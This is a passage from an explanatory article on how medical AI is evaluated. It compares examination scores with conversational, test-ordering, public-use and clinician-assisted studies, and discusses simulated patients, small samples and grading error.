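If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a fully confident answer earns on average

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

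points, so it is better to say "I don't know" when $p$ is below one half. Most multiple-choice tests of AI models reward guessing instead, because a wrong answer and a blank both score zero.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand over. Openly available models and those built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. An ordinary examination score might have predicted the accuracy ranking, but it contains no information about the other two rankings.

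The size of the penalty is also a judgement. RadLE 2.0 deducts the same number of points for all mistakes made with equal confidence, although in practice missing a cancer is far worse than misnaming a harmless cyst.

### The same cases as vignettes and as conversations

An examination vignette contains the facts a doctor would otherwise have to collect. To measure how much this helps a model, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) presented the same 2,000 cases as vignettes and as conversations in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks*. They took 1,800 cases from MedQA and 100 skin cases from an online question bank, and wrote 100 new skin cases.

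In the conversations, one language model played the patient, using the vignette to answer questions in everyday language. The model under test asked questions until it was confident of a diagnosis, and a third model compared that diagnosis with the correct one. In one example, a man in intensive care has a sudden blistering rash. The model under test asks about his age, how long he has had the rash, what he has touched and any new drugs, then diagnoses miliaria crystallina, a rash caused by blocked sweat ducts.

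The researchers ran both versions with four answer options and with none:

| Accuracy (%) | Vignette, options | Conversation, options | Vignette, no options | Conversation, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 16.9 |
| Mistral 7B (v2) | 63.7 | 42.6 | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.5 | 31.9 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

To help explain the drop, Johri and colleagues also condensed each conversation into a single paragraph containing only what the simulated patient had revealed. With answer options, GPT-4 scored 66.9% on these summaries. Of the 19.3 points it lost between vignette and conversation, about 15 were therefore due to vignette details missing from the conversation, and about four to having to piece together scattered answers. Without options, missing information accounted for 21 of the 22 points lost.

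Poor questioning does not explain all the missing information. The researchers told the models to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history, but MedQA vignettes often also include laboratory results and physical examination findings, which a patient cannot supply. The vignette in the rash case, for example, includes the detail that the blisters broke only under firm pressure. A doctor who could not touch the patient would miss that too, so measuring how much of the drop was due to the models would require doctors' scores on the same conversations. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the experiment with neurosurgery board questions and also found lower accuracy in conversations. Its system added structured access to objective clinical data, which helped.

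The examination format would have ranked Johri and colleagues' four models correctly, since their order is the same in every column apart from one tie. But these models were easy to rank because they differed widely in quality. Nobody could have predicted from GPT-4's examination score of 82% that it would be right only about a quarter of the time when it had to take the history and name the disease unaided. Part of the reason, Johri explains in an account by Harvard Medical School, is that examination questions often contain medical terms and buzzwords that make the diagnosis easier.

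All four models are now old, and systems designed for consultations have done much better. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) tested Google's AMIE, which tracks the information it has about the patient and uses this to steer the conversation. Eighteen specialists rated AMIE and primary care physicians on simulated text-chat consultations in which patients could upload images and documents. AMIE did better on 7 of 9 measures of handling the uploads and on 29 of 32 others, including diagnostic accuracy. Most doctors are not used to examining patients by text chat, which probably helped AMIE. Still, the result suggests that the losses Johri and colleagues measured are not a fixed limit of language models.

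### Choosing which tests to order

Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark, SDBench, goes further by letting the model order tests and adding up what they cost. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses such cases because they are puzzling. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences, for example about a man in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure and shadows on his lungs, and can then ask a question, order a specific test or commit to a diagnosis.

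A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. At first it answered "Not Available" when the published case did not include a requested test, but participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. The researchers then had it invent a plausible result instead. Because the Gatekeeper has the diagnosis, an invented result could hint at it. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

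The researchers also built MAI-DxO, a system that has one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to poor-value tests and one checks for errors. The preprint's main results were:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
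| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

An examination could have predicted that o3 would be more accurate than GPT-4o. On the Japanese radiology boards, for instance, o3 scored 72% and GPT-4o 52%. But a model cannot order anything in an examination, so the scores could not have predicted the costs. The systems in the third and fourth rows use the same underlying model and are nearly equally accurate, yet one way of organising the model's work costs less than a third as much as the other.

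Cost is a weakness of models working without such a system. In a comparison on 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended (Xi, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). Extra tests also expose patients to radiation, false alarms and delay.

*Science* published a revised version of Microsoft's study on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new figures. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases correctly, compared with 22% for physicians working from memory and 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references. On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

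The comparison with physicians is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points, and the system led by 33 points on the ordinary emergency cases, compared with 47 on the complex ones. As Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, the physicians were not specialists working together, which is how hospitals would normally handle cases this difficult. The study is good evidence that MAI-DxO is better at these puzzles than a generalist working alone.

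Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used emergency cases from a hospital. According to the magazine Reason, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave the information available at several stages of each patient's visit to a preview version of o1 and to two experienced physicians. Two other physicians judged the diagnoses without knowing their source. At triage, when the least information was available, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for the two experienced physicians.

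This result reflects well on examinations as well as on the model, since o1-preview had also scored 96% on MedQA. But one model cannot establish a correlation, and the sample may have been small. All three percentages are consistent with as few as 76 cases, which would give o1's score a margin of error of about ±11 points.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In the studies so far, the model either worked alone or questioned a simulated patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people use a model. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Control participants could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

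Each participant worked through one or two of ten scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others listed the conditions that would count as relevant.

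The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 | 301 |
| Relevant condition: model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Relevant condition: mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant condition: participant's answer | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | about 48% at most |
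| Right action: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Right action: participant's answer | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | about 43% |

(The 48% is calculated from the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of the other groups.)

People with a chatbot therefore did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing what to do. The table shows that models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, and that participants often left the condition out of their answers even when a model had mentioned it.

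Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants had to pick out the right one.

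The researchers checked whether examination scores would have predicted this. They found 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with the accuracy of the people using that model. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

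The participants were not ill. People with a real headache might describe it in more detail or take the advice more seriously, but fear could also make them worse at both. The three models are from 2024, and a newer model that asked more questions might recover some of the missing information, but people would still have to act on its advice.

### Doctors and nurses working with AI

Randomised trials give mixed evidence on whether language models help doctors, who might be expected to gain more than the public does because they know which facts matter and can spot bad advice. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, describes one trial in which access to a model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and another in which it improved their reasoning about how to manage patients. Bean and colleagues cite a further study in which physicians with a language model did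 only marginally better at diagnosis than those without, and both groups did worse than the model alone. They also cite an experiment in which AI help did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, although the AI alone did better than they did.

A simple example shows how a strong model can fail to help. Suppose a doctor would diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly and a model 90. Both are right on 65, only the model is right on 25, only the doctor is right on five, and both are wrong on the other five. If they never correct each other when both are wrong, the doctor's score with the model's help is

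$$65 + 25x + 5y$$

where $x$ is how often the doctor accepts the model's answer when only the model is right, and $y$ is how often the doctor rejects it when only the doctor is right. A cautious doctor with $x = 0.2$ and $y = 1$ gets 75. One who always accepts the model's answer ($x = 1$, $y = 0$) gets 90. A doctor who could always tell which answer was right would get 95. Examination scores give some idea of how good the model is by itself, but no information about $x$ or $y$, which depend on the doctor, the screen design and how well the model explains itself.

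In clinics, staff also have to open the tool. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a prospective trial in an emergency department where doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on. Doctors may most need a second opinion when they are tired. If they consult a tool for only a fifth of their patients, it can help at most that fifth, however accurate it is.

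Other deployments have gone well. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of an AI tool that helps nurses decide how urgently patients need care. Nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Reason also mentions a Swedish study, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, which suggests AI-assisted mammography could be better at detecting breast cancer.

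Triage and mammography tools are usually specialised systems trained on hospital data, and they aren't tested on medical examinations. Their success shows that an AI system can be useful in a clinic without any evidence of general medical knowledge, if it does one task well and staff use it. It doesn't show that a language model with a high examination score would help in the same way.

Deployment can also have effects that testing the AI alone would not reveal. The Decoder describes a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they detected precancerous growths at a rate of 22.4%, down from 28.4% earlier. Other changes over the same period may explain the drop, but a hospital would want to know whether its doctors were losing skill before relying on them to catch a model's mistakes.

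### Simulated patients, small samples and disputed answers

Simulated patients allow a model to be tested on thousands of conversations with much less human work. Johri and colleagues estimate that 10,000 conversations would take people about 1,150 hours to act out and assess, compared with two or three days of computing and about 16 hours of experts' time using simulated patients. This approach depends on the language model behaving enough like a patient. Bean and colleagues tested this by repeating their study with language models in place of the participants. The simulated users identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the real participants did. Across scenarios, their success at identifying conditions was unrelated to that of real participants, and their success at choosing the right action was only weakly related.

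*MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of diagnostic conversations, cites research showing that real patients sometimes resist a doctor's assessment or try to renegotiate it. A simulated patient that politely answers every question tests how well a model takes a history, but not whether it can persuade a frightened person to go to hospital.

Small sets of cases limit these studies as much as they limit examinations. Each RadLE case accounts for two percentage points of the score. Bean and colleagues had 2,400 responses, which is plenty for comparing the groups, but all came from the same ten scenarios. Those scenarios describe common conditions, so more participants would not have shown how people use a chatbot when they have a rare disease.

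New models also come out faster than studies are published. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. The Harvard study of o1-preview appeared two months later. How much this delay matters depends on the finding. Within three months, GPT-5's 30% score on RadLE no longer showed how well the best models performed. The finding that people leave out symptoms when they describe an illness will probably stay valid for longer, because it is about how people behave.

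The reference standards in these studies are as open to dispute as examination keys. Datta and colleagues excluded images with a broad range of possible diagnoses, which makes the marking fair but removes a kind of case that radiologists often face. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models working alone disagreed with the three doctors about the right action 44% of the time. Some of those answers may have been dangerous and others just more cautious than the doctors preferred.

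Language models mark many of the free-text diagnoses, which adds another source of error. Nori and colleagues had physicians check 112 of their grader's verdicts, and they disagreed with five, mostly because the grader was too strict. Agreement is not always so close. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), another test based on conversations, the best grader matched the majority verdict of human reviewers 88% to 90% of the time. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct diagnoses and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy is

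$$0.9a + 0.1(1-a)$$

A model that is right 80% of the time would score 74%, and one that is right 30% of the time would score 34%. The grader's errors would therefore shrink the measured gap between the two models from 50 percentage points to 40.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, but had given no start date by late October 2026. Researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. Where the two differ, the researchers will need to follow the patients long enough to find out which assessment was right.
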